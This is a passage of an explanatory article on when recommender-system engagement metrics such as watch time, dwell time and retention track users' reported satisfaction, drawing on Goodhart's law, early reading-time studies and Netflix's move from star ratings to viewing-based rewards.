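# When Engagement Metrics in Recommender Systems Tracked Users' Reported Satisfaction

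## What engagement and reported satisfaction measure, and what it takes for one to track the other

A recommender system is software that picks a few items to show each person from a catalog too large to browse. Such systems fill YouTube's home page, Netflix's rows of films, Spotify's playlists, and the feeds of Facebook and the Chinese short-video app Kuaishou. They learn mostly from behavior, such as what people click, how long they watch and what they share. The companies that run them generally say they want satisfied users, and many also survey users about their satisfaction. Sometimes engagement and reported satisfaction rise together, but sometimes a company increases engagement while reported satisfaction stays flat or falls.

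### How a recommender ranks items

*Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a guide for policymakers and product designers, divides recommendation into four stages. The platform first removes items that break its rules. A fast, crude filter then cuts the remaining pool, which can contain billions of items, to a set of candidates. A ranking model gives each candidate a ranking score and sorts by it. A last pass reorders the list, for instance so that one source doesn't fill the screen.

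The ranking score is usually a weighted sum of predictions. For each user and candidate item, the system estimates the chance of a click, a like, a share and so on, multiplies each estimate by a weight, and adds the results. X (formerly Twitter) documents this form for its main feed. In the weights it published in August 2026, copying a link to a post counts 40 times as much as liking it, according to Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*.

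In an invented example, a recommender scores posts using only likes, with a weight of 1, and copied links, with a weight of 40. A post with a 10% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a copied link scores 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.14. A post with a 5% chance of a like and a 0.3% chance of a copied link scores 0.05 + 0.12 = 0.17, so it ranks higher.

Twitter's earlier formula, the first that a major social media platform published, worked the same way, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*. *ReAlign* (2026), a recent design, also works this way, with separate predictions for clicks, watch time, likes and shares. Its weights represent the operator's product preferences, so someone at the company has to decide how much a share counts. Full production formulas are messier, often with hundreds of extra terms, as Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) report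 in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, based on a workshop with staff of seven platforms.

### Engagement, retention and survey answers

Engagement is any recorded action on an item, such as a click, a like, a share or time spent. Watch time is how long a user plays a video, and dwell time is how long they spend on text. Retention is whether users come back or keep their subscription. Cunningham (2023) argues in *Ranking by Engagement* that company leaders care most about retention and treat engagement as a means to it, and that teams get engagement targets mainly because engagement is easier to measure.

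Reported satisfaction is how users answer survey questions about an item or a service. The question can be about one item (an item-level survey), such as "Is this item worth your time?", or about the service or a whole session (a user-level survey), such as "How was your experience today?" Stated preference is slightly different. It is what users say they want to see, which may not match what they click or turn out to enjoy.

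Companies often call likes and retention "satisfaction" too, which causes a lot of confusion. A like takes one tap and is often visible to other people, so users can like a photo to greet a friend as much as to show what they think of it. Moehring and colleagues put long-term retention among the clearer signals of what users value. That seems to overrate retention a little, because people keep subscriptions they have forgotten about and cancel services they liked once they have finished the one series they came for.

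Watch time is even harder to interpret. The same guide lists long watch time as both a deliberate, effortful signal and an ambiguous one. Someone who watches all of a twenty-minute repair video may have found it excellent, or may have been waiting for the one useful instruction at the end.

### Goodhart's law

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people optimize in place of the one they want. Goodhart's law is the standard warning about proxies: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) traces that wording from the economist Charles Goodhart's remark about monetary policy, through Keith Hoskin's reformulation, to Marilyn Strathern, who popularized it. Goodhart himself wrote in 1975, in a sentence quoted in *Embedded Agency* (2019), only that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people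 put pressure on them for control.

If the popular version of Goodhart's law always held, watch time would have stopped indicating satisfaction soon after platforms began to maximize it. When a platform deliberately raised watch time and satisfaction in surveys rose too, either the link between them was stronger than the law suggests, or something else in the system, perhaps a penalty on clickbait, maintained it. Such cases are more informative than failures alone, because people already expect the two measures to diverge.

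### Across items, across users, across changes

"Watch time tracks satisfaction" can mean at least three things:

- Across items: people give higher ratings to the videos they watch longer.
- Across users: people who watch more are more satisfied with the service.
- Across changes: an adjustment to the ranking that raises watch time also raises reported satisfaction.

Only the claim about changes shows that optimizing the metric was safe, because it is the only one tested by raising watch time, as an optimizer would, and measuring the effect on satisfaction.

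Comparing engagement with satisfaction across users is easiest, but probably the most misleading. Cunningham (2023), in *Experiment Interpretation and Extrapolation*, breaks a user's engagement on a given day into temperament, mood, the content on offer, and distractions such as messages and notifications. A ranking change alters the content. A cheerful person with free evenings will watch a lot and also give high survey ratings, which produces a correlation across users even if the content has no effect on satisfaction. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Chou and colleagues, 2024), a Netflix paper, gives an example in which the sign flips. Clicks can be positively correlated with conversions (such as purchases or sign-ups) in ordinary data, even though a change that makes items more like clickbait raises clicks and lowers conversions.

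Comparing ratings across items leaves a similar gap. Even if viewers rate the videos they finish more highly, a platform can raise watch time by favoring longer videos, or ones that delay the answer until the end, and the earlier ratings don't show how people will feel about a feed full of those.

The direct way to check is an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to two versions of a system and compares the outcomes. To measure lasting effects, a company can keep a holdout, a random group of users who stay on an older version for months or years. With either method, both groups usually watch videos by the same creators. If creators respond to the new ranking by making worse videos, both groups get them, and the comparison doesn't show the decline.

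Pooling many A/B tests can also mislead, because the two groups in each test always differ slightly by chance. If the test group happens to contain more enthusiasts, its watch time and survey scores will both be higher even if the change did nothing. Cunningham simulated 20 tests with a million users each and no real effect in any of them. The noise in the two metrics correlated at 0.8, and regressing one set of measured effects on the other gave an entirely spurious slope of about 0.8. Bibaut and colleagues found the same distortion between a short-term and a long-term metric in 96 real comparisons at Netflix. The slope was about 50% steeper when they cut the tests down to one million users than at 15 million. One remedy is to split each test's users into random halves, then measure the effect on watch time in one half and the effect on satisfaction in the other.

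*The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) used this splitting on 262 experiments at the online retailer Zalando. Among 69 candidate proxies, those that correlated more strongly with the target metric across customers also tended to have experimental effects that agreed more closely with the target's, with a rank correlation of 0.65. Correlation across users may therefore be a decent way to shortlist proxies. However, the target was a business metric, and a few experiments dominated the archive so heavily that, for a typical candidate, it was equivalent to about ten experiments.

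Medicine has the same problem with stand-ins for patient outcomes. *PROXIMA* (2026) cites criteria that Prentice set out in 1989 for when a treatment's effect on a stand-in can substitute for its effect on the real outcome. Roughly, the treatment must affect the outcome only through the stand-in. A ranking change would therefore have to affect satisfaction only through watch time, which is a very demanding condition that one bad category of video is enough to violate.

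### How selection can reverse a correlation

An invented example shows how. Suppose a catalog holds 10,000 videos, and measure both watch time and satisfaction in standard deviations (SD), the usual unit of spread around an average. If the two correlate at r across videos and the relation is linear, a video's expected satisfaction is simply r times its watch time:

expected satisfaction = r × watch time (both in SD from the average)

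A video 2 SD above average in watch time therefore has an expected satisfaction 2r SD above average. That is 0.4 SD if the correlation r is 0.2, and 1 SD if it is 0.5. If the data are normally distributed, the top 5% of videos by watch time average about 2 SD above the mean, so showing only those videos raises average satisfaction by roughly these amounts. Selecting on watch time thus helps even when r is only 0.2. *Embedded Agency* calls the shortfall between 2 and 2r regressional Goodhart, the ordinary result of selecting on an imperfect proxy.

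Replacing 100 of the videos, or 1% of the catalog, with gripping ones that people regret lowers the overall correlation from 0.5 to about 0.38, or from 0.2 to about 0.11, but leaves it positive. The replacements have watch time 4 SD above the ordinary average and satisfaction 2 SD below it. The table gives the average satisfaction of the videos that the system would show, in SD from the average ordinary video.

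| Videos shown, by watch time | r = 0.5, ordinary videos only | r = 0.5, with 100 regretted videos | r = 0.2, ordinary videos only | r = 0.2, with 100 regretted videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | +0.88 | +0.61 | +0.35 | +0.12 |
| Top 5% | +1.03 | +0.46 | +0.41 | −0.06 |
| Top 2% | +1.21 | −0.33 | +0.48 | −0.73 |
| Top 1% | +1.33 | −2.0 | +0.53 | −2.0 |

When all the videos are ordinary, recommending a smaller share from the top of the engagement ranking always raises satisfaction. Once videos that users regret watching are included, being more selective raises satisfaction up to a point and then lowers it, because those videos are concentrated at the very top of the ranking. Real recommenders select a much smaller share than the top 1%.

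In the same example, at r = 0.5, an A/B test that moved users from randomly chosen videos to the top 10% would show satisfaction rising by about 0.6 SD. A later test that moved them from the top 10% to the top 2% would show it falling by more than 0.9 SD, even though watch time rises in both tests. A good result for one change is evidence about changes of that kind and size, but it may not carry over to the next change.

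*Embedded Agency* calls this extremal Goodhart, where optimization pushes into a region in which the old correlation no longer holds. We can expect such a region in a real catalog because engagement measures immediate appeal. Cunningham compares this to buying apples on looks alone, which would get us beautiful apples with little taste. Selecting for immediate appeal is mostly harmless for jokes and pictures, where the appeal is what people want, but it is worse for news or advice. A publisher who doesn't care about truth can choose any headline, while an honest one can use only true ones, so the most clickable headlines will be disproportionately false.

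Majka and El-Mhamdi's mathematical analysis of Goodhart's law supports both halves of the example. They model the proxy as the goal plus a discrepancy. If both are normally distributed and the goal varies more than the discrepancy, the expected goal rises without limit as selection on the proxy gets stricter, but the correlation between proxy and goal among the selected items shrinks toward zero. They call this case benign. The correlation also shrinks in the invented catalog, where with only ordinary videos and r = 0.5, it is 0.21 within the top 5%. So a weak correlation among the items users were shown is poor evidence that the proxy has failed.

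*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that when discrepancies between proxy and goal are thick-tailed, meaning that huge gaps are rare but not vanishingly so, the proxy can become negatively correlated with the goal as selection tightens. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that safely picking the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995, which no behavioral metric will reach. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a worse case, in which large discrepancies coincide with low values of the goal, and strict selection drives the expected goal down to its minimum. The regretted videos are a crude example of this. Which case applies to a platform depends on its catalog, which can change once creators learn what the ranking rewards.

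### What surveys get wrong

The discussion so far has treated survey answers as the truth, but they have problems too. Few people answer, and those who do differ from the rest. They may be more loyal, more annoyed or less busy. Showing the question to a random sample of users doesn't fix this, because the users who answer still aren't representative. If a new ranking drives away the annoyed users who used to reply, average reported satisfaction goes up even though no one has become happier. Behavioral data has a similar flaw. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a small fraction of users often produces most of the engagement, and they count the random display of surveys as an advantage.

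Survey answers depend heavily on how the question and its response options are worded. Participants in the workshop had often seen large differences between answers when people were asked whether a post makes you angry and when they were asked whether it would make people angry. Several had trouble getting ratings other than 4 or 5 on five-point scales, and "worth your time" was such a low bar that it hardly separated good items from very good ones. YouTube at one point used a scale with one option below "good" and three above it, up to "absolutely outstanding".

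A single ranking change also rarely shifts the results of user-level surveys enough to detect. By the standard formula, a test with an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.01 SD needs about 157,000 answers in each group. At a hypothetical response rate of 1%, the company would have to ask nearly 16 million people per group. Only the largest platforms can do that, so a smaller one that finds "no effect on satisfaction" may have surveyed too few people to detect one.

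## 1994 to 2014: first tests of reading and viewing time against ratings

The first recommender systems relied on ratings, and users got tired of giving them. Recording reading time requires no extra effort from readers and works for every item they open, so in the 1990s researchers began testing whether it could substitute for ratings. They recorded how long people spent on each item and also asked them to rate it. They called reading time implicit feedback, and ratings, such as a score out of five, explicit feedback.

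### Usenet messages

Morita and Shinoda (1994), in *Information Filtering Based on User Behavior Analysis and Best Match Text Retrieval*, followed eight people for six weeks as they read Usenet, an early network of online discussion groups. Reading time correlated strongly with the readers' own ratings, according to a review by Oard and Kim (2001), *Modeling Information Content Using Observable Behavior*. Morita and Shinoda then simulated a filter that treated any message read for more than 20 seconds as relevant. It found more of the relevant messages, and fewer irrelevant ones, than a filter based on the messages that readers had explicitly rated as relevant. The result is surprising, and eight readers are too few to give it much weight.

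*GroupLens* (Konstan, Miller and colleagues, 1997) reported a much larger test, a seven-week public trial in 1996. Using modified Usenet software, 250 volunteers submitted 47,569 ratings in groups on subjects such as programming, recipes and jokes. The top rating, 5, meant "this article is great, I would like to see more like it." Average reading time rose with the rating, regardless of the article's length. The GroupLens system predicted how much a user would like an article from the ratings of people who had agreed with that user before. Predictions based on reading times instead of ratings were nearly as accurate.

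The ratings-based predictions were a modest benchmark, though, because their correlation with users' actual ratings was 0.62 for jokes, 0.55 for Linux development and only 0.33 for recipes.

Usenet was also an easy case, because readers wanted only 5% to 30% of the articles in a typical group and could dismiss an unwanted one in a few seconds. Much of the correlation may therefore come from the difference between articles people abandoned at once and articles they read. If so, reading time is good for identifying junk, but it may not show whether an article someone read for two minutes was better than one they read for one minute.

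### Web pages in a university lab

In *Implicit Interest Indicators*, Claypool, Le and colleagues (2001) extended these tests to web pages. They built a browser that logged time, scrolling and mouse activity, and asked users to rate their interest whenever they left a page. More than 80 people used it to visit over 2,500 pages. Time on the page and the amount of scrolling both correlated strongly with the ratings, but the number of mouse clicks did not. These were clicks made while on a page, so the result doesn't show whether choosing a link to a page indicates interest.

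*Curious Browsers*, a set of slides by Brown and Claypool, gives more detail on the project. The browser ran on about 40 computers in two university labs for about two weeks, and the users had no set task and didn't know the purpose of the experiment. Median time on a page ranged from 13.4 to 26.8 seconds, depending on the rating. Brown and Claypool report that time and scrolling each predicted ratings with about 70% accuracy, but they counted a prediction as wrong only if it missed the user's rating by more than two points. On a five-point scale, guessing 3 for every page would be 100% accurate by that standard, so 70% is not impressive.

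A second experiment, with about 80 people and 1,000 pages, weakens the case further. Time on the page was no longer a statistically significant predictor, although the mouse's horizontal movement was. The smaller number of pages may explain this, and Brown and Claypool also used a different statistical procedure. Still, time on the page is probably not a very strong indicator, since it was significant in only one of two similar experiments.

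### Fourteen weeks of ordinary use

Kelly and Belkin (2004), in *Display Time as Implicit Feedback*, suspected that earlier studies had found a link between viewing time and ratings because each looked at one kind of activity or ignored what people were trying to do. They gave seven PhD students laptops that recorded all their activity for fourteen weeks. Each week the students sorted the pages they had visited by task and rated each page's usefulness on a seven-point scale. The students chose and named the tasks themselves, from writing a dissertation to running a fantasy soccer league.

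Display time, the time a page was open in the active browser window, had a statistically significant relationship with usefulness for only one of the seven students. It differed significantly by task for five students. One student kept news pages open longer than shopping pages, and another kept news pages open longer than pages about jobs.

Kelly and Belkin acknowledge that seven people is a tiny sample, but lack of data doesn't fully explain the result. One of the students whose times had no significant relationship with their ratings had nearly a thousand pages with usable times, enough to detect quite a weak relationship. But that student's ratings barely varied (SD 0.8 points). Most of the students rated pages fairly high on average, presumably because they had chosen to open them, and such selection weakens correlations.

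Reading time was also hard to measure reliably. The logging software on the laptops sometimes failed, and Kelly and Belkin had hoped to fill the gaps with times from a proxy server, a computer that relayed the students' page requests. But for the 2,776 pages with both measurements, the correlation between the two was only 0.013, so they discarded the server times. A company that logs only page requests could easily conclude that reading time is useless without having measured it.

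### Why the lab and everyday use gave different answers

In a short lab session, people usually do one kind of thing without interruptions and rate each page as they leave it, so differences in viewing time mostly reflect differences between the pages. Over fourteen weeks, the same person reads essays, checks train times and leaves a page open while making coffee. The studies also asked people to rate different things. Claypool and colleagues asked about interest, which tends to keep people on a page. Kelly and Belkin asked about usefulness for a task, and a page can be extremely useful to someone who spends only five seconds finding an address on it.

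Mixing tasks can hide much of the correlation between display time and usefulness. Suppose the two correlate at 0.5 within each task, but typical display times differ between tasks, for reasons unrelated to usefulness, by enough to make the overall variance of display time four times the variance within a task. The correlation across all pages is then 0.5 divided by the square root of 4, or 0.25, even though it is still 0.5 within each task.

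If differences between tasks were the only thing hiding the relationship between time and usefulness, the relationship should appear once task is taken into account. Kelly and Belkin found no significant interaction between task, usefulness and time for any student. They had little chance of finding one, because a student with 33 tasks and seven possible ratings has 231 combinations, many with little or no data.

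White and Kelly (2006), in *A Study on the Effects of Personalization and Task Information on Implicit Feedback Performance*, had more success with the same students' logs by grouping the tasks into nine types. For each type, they set a cut-off based on median display times in a sample of 412 pages and treated any page displayed for at least that long as useful.

| Type of task | Cut-off in seconds |
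|---|---|
| Teaching | 29 |
| News and weather | 23 |
| Entertainment | 23 |
| Hobbies and personal interests | 12 |
| Travel | 9 |
| Academic research | 8 |
| Personal communication | 8 |
| Shopping and selling | 6 |
| Jobs, career and funding | 4 |

They then tested whether the cut-offs improved search. A program took words from the pages that passed the cut-off, added them to a query, and searched the other pages the students had visited. After 20 pages of feedback, cut-offs set by task gave results 20% better than a single cut-off of 11 seconds, on a standard measure of how high the useful pages ranked. Cut-offs set for each person, which ran from 4 to 49 seconds, gave results 26% worse. Each average covered only 11 to 14 searches by then, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

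The failure of personal cut-offs is odd, since Kelly and Belkin had recommended modeling individuals. White and Kelly suggest that people doing the same kind of task may behave more alike than one person does across different tasks. But *Personalized Models of Search Satisfaction*, which used logs from a large commercial search engine, reports that models fitted to individual searchers predicted satisfaction better than one model for everyone. My guess is that the results differ because a model that can learn from many aspects of someone's behavior uses more data than a single cut-off estimated from a few dozen pages.

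### Search satisfaction and the 30-second rule

Dwell time came into routine use in web search. For *Evaluating Implicit Measures to Improve Web Search* (2005), Fox, Karnawat and colleagues used a browser plug-in to collect satisfaction ratings from people as they searched. They modeled those ratings using clicks, dwell time on the results and how the session ended, and found a strong correlation between search activity and satisfaction. Including the ending makes sense because a short visit probably means something different if the person then retries the search than if they stop.

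Many later researchers took a much simpler rule from this work, counting a click on a search result as satisfied if the visit lasted at least 30 seconds. The rule filters out some accidental clicks and clicks on misleading titles, but 30 seconds is longer than all nine of White and Kelly's cut-offs.

*Modeling Dwell Time to Predict Click-level Satisfaction* (Kim, Hassan and colleagues, 2014) gives two examples of clicks that the 30-second rule misclassifies. The rule counts a click as satisfied if the user stays on the page for at least 30 seconds. Someone searching for "abdominal aortic aneurysm" spent 55 seconds on a difficult medical page, but human judges labeled the click dissatisfied. Someone looking for a side dish to go with chicken parm spent 19 seconds on an easy page, and the judges labeled that click satisfied.

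These mistakes don't cancel out across pages. In an invented example, an easy page and a hard page each satisfy half of their visitors. Satisfied visits average 30 seconds and dissatisfied visits 10 seconds on the easy page, compared with 120 and 40 seconds on the hard page. Visit lengths in the example follow an exponential distribution, so longer visits are steadily rarer.

| | Easy page | Hard page |
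|---|---|---|
| Satisfied visits of 30 seconds or more | 37% | 78% |
| Dissatisfied visits of 30 seconds or more | 5% | 47% |
| All visits that the rule counts as satisfied | 21% | 63% |
| Visits that were really satisfied | 50% | 50% |

Ranking pages by their share of visits lasting at least 30 seconds would put the hard page far ahead, even though the two pages are equally satisfying. If each page's cut-off is instead the length at which a visitor is equally likely to be satisfied or dissatisfied, about 16 seconds for the easy page and 66 for the hard one, both pages score 38%. This makes comparisons between pages much fairer, but the share of individual visits misclassified falls only from about 34% to 31%, so one visit's dwell time remains a poor guide to whether that visitor was satisfied.

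### How Kim and colleagues replaced the fixed cut-off

Kim and colleagues interpreted dwell time differently depending on the page and the query. They grouped clicks by attributes such as topic, query type and reading difficulty, using a decision tree to find combinations that mattered, for example hard text about medicines. Within each group, they fitted one distribution of dwell times for satisfied clicks and another for dissatisfied clicks. Because a new click may not fall into any existing group, they trained another model to estimate both distributions from the click's attributes. A final classifier predicted satisfaction, partly from how close the click's dwell time was to each distribution.

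Fitting so many distributions takes a lot of labeled clicks, and human labels are expensive. Kim and colleagues therefore collected 104,000 clicks from a commercial search engine's logs and labeled them automatically. They counted a click as dissatisfied if the searcher then rephrased the query, and as satisfied otherwise. They then tested their model on a separate set of human-labeled clicks, where it predicted satisfaction significantly better than baselines that used dwell time and other standard signals. They concluded that a page's topic, length and readability were all critical to interpreting the time spent on it.

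However, the human labels came from judges rather than from the searchers themselves. The judges looked at the query, the searches before and after it, and the page, then estimated how satisfied the searcher had been. They could tell when a page didn't answer the query, but not when the searcher found it tedious or already knew what it said. They labeled 82.8% of clicks satisfied, so a program that called every click satisfied would have been right that often. Kim and colleagues discarded most of the satisfied clicks to get an even split of 3,204. This is a sensible way to train and compare models, but it doesn't show how much the method would gain on ordinary traffic.

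### Conditions behind the positive results

Reading time matched ratings most closely when people were doing a single kind of task, and when that task was reading for its own sake. Someone browsing a discussion group stays with a message because it is interesting, but someone looking up a fact wants to leave as soon as possible, so a long visit may mean that the page is badly organized. Oard and Kim describe an experiment in which every journal article that people printed was relevant, though they had spent very little time reading many of these articles on screen.

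Similar lengths probably also helped reading time track ratings. Konstan and colleagues found that an article's length made no difference on Usenet, while Kim and colleagues found that length was critical on the web. These findings can both be true, because Usenet readers spent an average of only 10 to 60 seconds on an article, so its length could have little effect. In a catalog that mixes one-minute clips with hour-long lectures, raw viewing time would favor the lectures almost regardless of quality.

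People who posted on Usenet had no incentive to make their posts take longer to read, and GroupLens did not plan to make full use of reading time until its next trial. The search data are less free of such incentives, because by 2014 commercial search engines were already using clicks and other behavior to improve their results.

All of these findings are correlations across items, and most predate YouTube's switch to watch time in 2012. None of the researchers changed a live ranking to increase reading time and then asked people whether they were more satisfied. Morita and Shinoda's filter and White and Kelly's search program came closest, but both used records of past reading, so the readers never saw what the programs selected.

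## 2006 to 2026: Netflix moves from star ratings to viewing and retention

The early researchers wanted to know whether behavior could replace ratings that people were tired of giving. Netflix had plenty of ratings and based its recommendations on them for years, then decided that viewing was the better guide.

### Predicting stars

When Netflix mainly mailed DVDs, it treated recommendation as predicting how many stars, from 1 to 5, a member would give a film. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015) explain in *The Netflix Recommender System* that the company knew which discs it had sent out, but a rating was its main sign that a member had watched one. In 2006 Netflix opened the Netflix Prize, a public competition to predict members' ratings more accurately, and it was still using algorithms from the competition in 2015.

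The winning system of 2009 resembled matrix factorization, according to Kellogg Insight's *What Lures Netflix Viewers?* This method uses past ratings to learn a short list of numbers for each member and each film, then multiplies the paired numbers and adds the products to predict new ratings. If a member's numbers are 2 and −1 and a film's are 0.5 and 0.3, the result is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.3 = 0.7, so the system predicts a rating 0.7 stars higher than it otherwise would.

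A predicted star rating estimates how much someone will like a film once they have watched it, but not whether they will choose it tonight. That choice matters on a streaming service because members browse only briefly. Netflix's consumer research suggested that a typical member loses interest after 60 to 90 seconds, having looked at 10 to 20 titles, so a film they would admire but never start takes one of the few places they will look at. Streaming also gave Netflix much more data, including what each member watched, when, on which device, and which recommendations they passed over. By 2015 Netflix no longer relied on predicted ratings to choose what to recommend, though it still displayed one beside each title.

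### Admired films and watched films

Todd Yellin, then Netflix's vice president of product, described a big gap between how people rated things and what they watched. Tubefilter's *Netflix Officially Ditches Its Star Ratings* (2017) reports his example of a member who gives five stars to a documentary about unrest in Ukraine and three to the latest Adam Sandler film.

Star ratings record members' opinions of a film, which viewing data do not. A member who finished a film and regretted it can give it one star, and a member who loved it can give it five, even though their viewing records look identical. But viewing data reflect what suits people when they are tired on a weeknight, which a rating of a film's merits can easily miss.

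Which of Yellin's two films Netflix should put on the homepage depends on what members would do otherwise. Suppose Netflix shows each film to 1,000 members. Twenty play the documentary and would give it 5 stars, and 200 play the comedy and would give it 3. If they would otherwise have spent the evening on something worth 2 stars to them, the comedy adds 200 stars in total and the documentary adds 60. If they would otherwise have found something worth 4 stars, the comedy subtracts 200 and the documentary adds 20. Netflix therefore can't tell which film is the better choice from ratings and plays alone. An A/B test helps by showing whether the comedy increased members' total viewing or only replaced other viewing, but it doesn't measure how much they would have liked the alternative.

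### Thumbs replace stars

Netflix retired its star ratings in 2017. More than a year of testing had shown that many members misunderstood them, according to Netflix's *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs*. Stars on shopping and review sites are an average of everyone's reviews, but those on Netflix were a prediction of how much the individual member would like a title. Members who thought they were reviewing for others may have rated a film's importance instead of their own enjoyment, which would help explain the Ukraine documentary's rating.

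Members could now give a thumbs-up, or a thumbs-down that removed a title from their homepage. A "% Match" score replaced the predicted stars. *Netflix Is Replacing Star Ratings With Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down* (Samuelson, 2017) reports that Netflix tested the thumbs on hundreds of thousands of users in 2016 and that the thumbs tripled the number of ratings.

Tripling the number of ratings is useful because a recommender learns little from members who never rate anything. But it doesn't show that a thumb measures enjoyment better than a star, and a thumb carries less information. According to Frankel's *Netflix Adds Double Thumbs-Up to Content Recommendation Game*, users complained in surveys that one thumbs-up couldn't express how they felt about a show, so Netflix later added a double thumbs-up.

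### The case for judging by retention

In 2015, Netflix's revenue came entirely from monthly subscriptions that members could easily cancel, so Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, both then at the company, considered maximizing revenue through product changes "fairly equivalent" to maximizing the value members got from the service. A better recommender could increase revenue by keeping current members, bringing back former ones, or giving members something to recommend to their friends. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt regarded retention of current members as the main thing to measure in an A/B test. Such a test mostly misses the effect of members' recommendations to friends, because most of those friends are outside the test.

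Retention hardly moves. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt write that changing it by even 0.1 percentage points takes a very meaningful improvement, and that if half the members in a test stay, detecting such a change requires about 2 million members per group. That figure is optimistic because a measured difference of 0.1 points would only just reach statistical significance in a test that large, so the test would miss a true difference of that size about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 3.9 million members per group.

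Netflix also looked at medium-term engagement, meaning how much members watched during a test of two to six months. It reported that improvements in engagement correlated strongly with improvements in retention, but gave no figures. In the clearest successes, of which there were several a year, members watched more from the changed part of the site, watched more Netflix overall, and canceled less. More often, total viewing rose without a detectable change in retention, and more often still, only viewing from the changed part of the site rose.

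When retention rose but viewing didn't, Gomez-Uribe and Hunt tended to assume chance and repeat the test, and the gain usually disappeared. Repeating the test was statistically reasonable, but the same pattern would appear if a change helped people find one excellent film and stop there, satisfied, instead of sampling three mediocre ones. A repeat test could confirm such a change, but only if its effect on retention were large enough to detect twice without supporting evidence from viewing figures.

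Netflix also distrusted what customers asked for. They wanted as much choice as possible, but a few compelling choices worked better. Netflix once compared two lists of shows similar to *House of Cards*. People tended to think the list with the original British version looked more relevant, but the other list, which leaned more on popular titles, won the A/B test. The test measured viewing and retention, so it did not show whether members who used the winning list were happier with what they watched.

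### How much a renewed subscription reveals

Paying for another month is more deliberate than clicking on a thumbnail, and clickbait alone probably won't keep people paying for years. But I would hesitate to treat retention as a measure of satisfaction.

Renewal is a yes-or-no decision about the entire service, so it doesn't change when a subscriber who would have renewed anyway becomes more satisfied. Price, new shows and rival services also influence the decision. Several people with different tastes often share one account, and only one of them pays. In 2015 Netflix lost a low single-digit percentage of subscribers each month, and much of that loss came from failed payments rather than subscribers choosing to leave.

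Retention can also favor things that people would criticize if asked. Someone who stays up too late watching every night may regret it and still renew reliably. A survey could pick up that regret, but billing records would not.

### Proxy rewards

Netflix can use retention to compare a few finished algorithms, but it can't easily use retention to train one. Members decide whether to renew about once a month, after seeing a huge number of recommendations. In 2015 a homepage had about 40 rows of up to 75 videos each. When someone cancels, it is very hard to tell which recommendation led to it, or whether the cause was something unrelated, such as a new baby or an expired card. And because nearly everyone renews, good and bad recommendations mostly lead to the same outcome.

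Pan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix*, describe the company's alternative, which the same team had outlined at the RecSys conference in 2023. They treat recommendation as a contextual bandit, a problem in which a system observes a situation, takes an action and receives a reward. The situation is a member's visit, the action is the choice of what to show, and the reward is a proxy calculated from what the member then does with a recommended title, such as playing it, finishing it or giving it a thumbs-up.

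The simplest reward gives 1 point for a play and 0 otherwise. Pan and colleagues call this a strong baseline but warn that optimizing for it too heavily promotes clickbait. In an invented example, Netflix shows two series to 100 members each and uses a richer reward that gives 1 point for a play, 4 for finishing, 5 for a thumbs-up and −8 for a thumbs-down.

| | Plays | Finishes | Thumbs up | Thumbs down | Reward from plays alone | Richer reward |
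|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series A | 30 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 30 | 35 |
| Series B | 15 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 15 | 70 |

Counting only plays puts series A far ahead, but the richer reward reverses the order. The ranking therefore depends heavily on the weights, which Netflix keeps adjusting. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) lists new weights for actions such as plays, play duration and thumbs among the routine changes Netflix made in early 2025.

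Finishing a series can take weeks, and many people never use the thumbs. If Netflix waited for all this feedback, its system would be out of date and especially bad at recommending new titles. So Pan and colleagues predict the missing feedback from what the member has done so far. Suppose someone watches two episodes of series B on the first night, and a model estimates a 60% chance that they will finish, a 15% chance of a thumbs-up and a 2% chance of a thumbs-down. The provisional reward is 1 + 0.6 × 4 + 0.15 × 5 − 0.02 × 8, or about 4 points. If they haven't returned after two weeks, the estimates might fall to 10%, 3% and 5%, and the reward to 1.15.

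This also gives Netflix an estimated thumbs-up or thumbs-down for members who never rate anything, much as some short-video apps now use survey questions that predict whether someone will return. The estimate may be wrong for these members if they differ from those who do rate, since the model learns to predict ratings only from people who give them.

### Better models, worse results

When Netflix's engineers improve a model's inputs or architecture, the new model often scores better on past data but has flat or negative results in A/B tests. Pan and colleagues say this usually happens because the proxy reward doesn't fully match long-term satisfaction. They consider the model's improvement real and try to fix the reward to suit it.

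Goodhart's law predicts something like this. Suppose the reward gives too much credit for watching four episodes in one night. A crude model can't accurately predict which members will do that, so the mistake has little effect. A better model identifies those members and recommends the shows that keep them up, so the same flawed reward does more damage.

The reward may not explain every disappointment, however. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt point out that tests on past data assume members would have behaved the same way under the new recommendations. A model that recommends very different titles is hard to judge by how members responded to the old ones. Adjusting the reward until a test succeeds is also risky. If a team tests ten versions that make no difference, and each has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better by luck, there is a 22% chance that at least one will. Repeating the winning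 test on new members would catch most of these false positives.

Pan and colleagues call what the A/B tests measure "long-term member satisfaction," and the ultimate goal is retention. So by their account, a reward is well designed if optimizing it improves later behavior.

### Shared noise in A/B tests

To find a good proxy, a company can look through its past A/B tests for a metric that rose and fell with retention. But shared noise, the chance differences between test groups that affect both metrics at once, can mislead it, as in Cunningham's simulation. Bibaut and colleagues give a formula for the distortion. In the notation of *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026), which uses the same decomposition for tests with n users in each group:

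covariance of measured effects = covariance of true effects + (2/n) × covariance of the metrics across users

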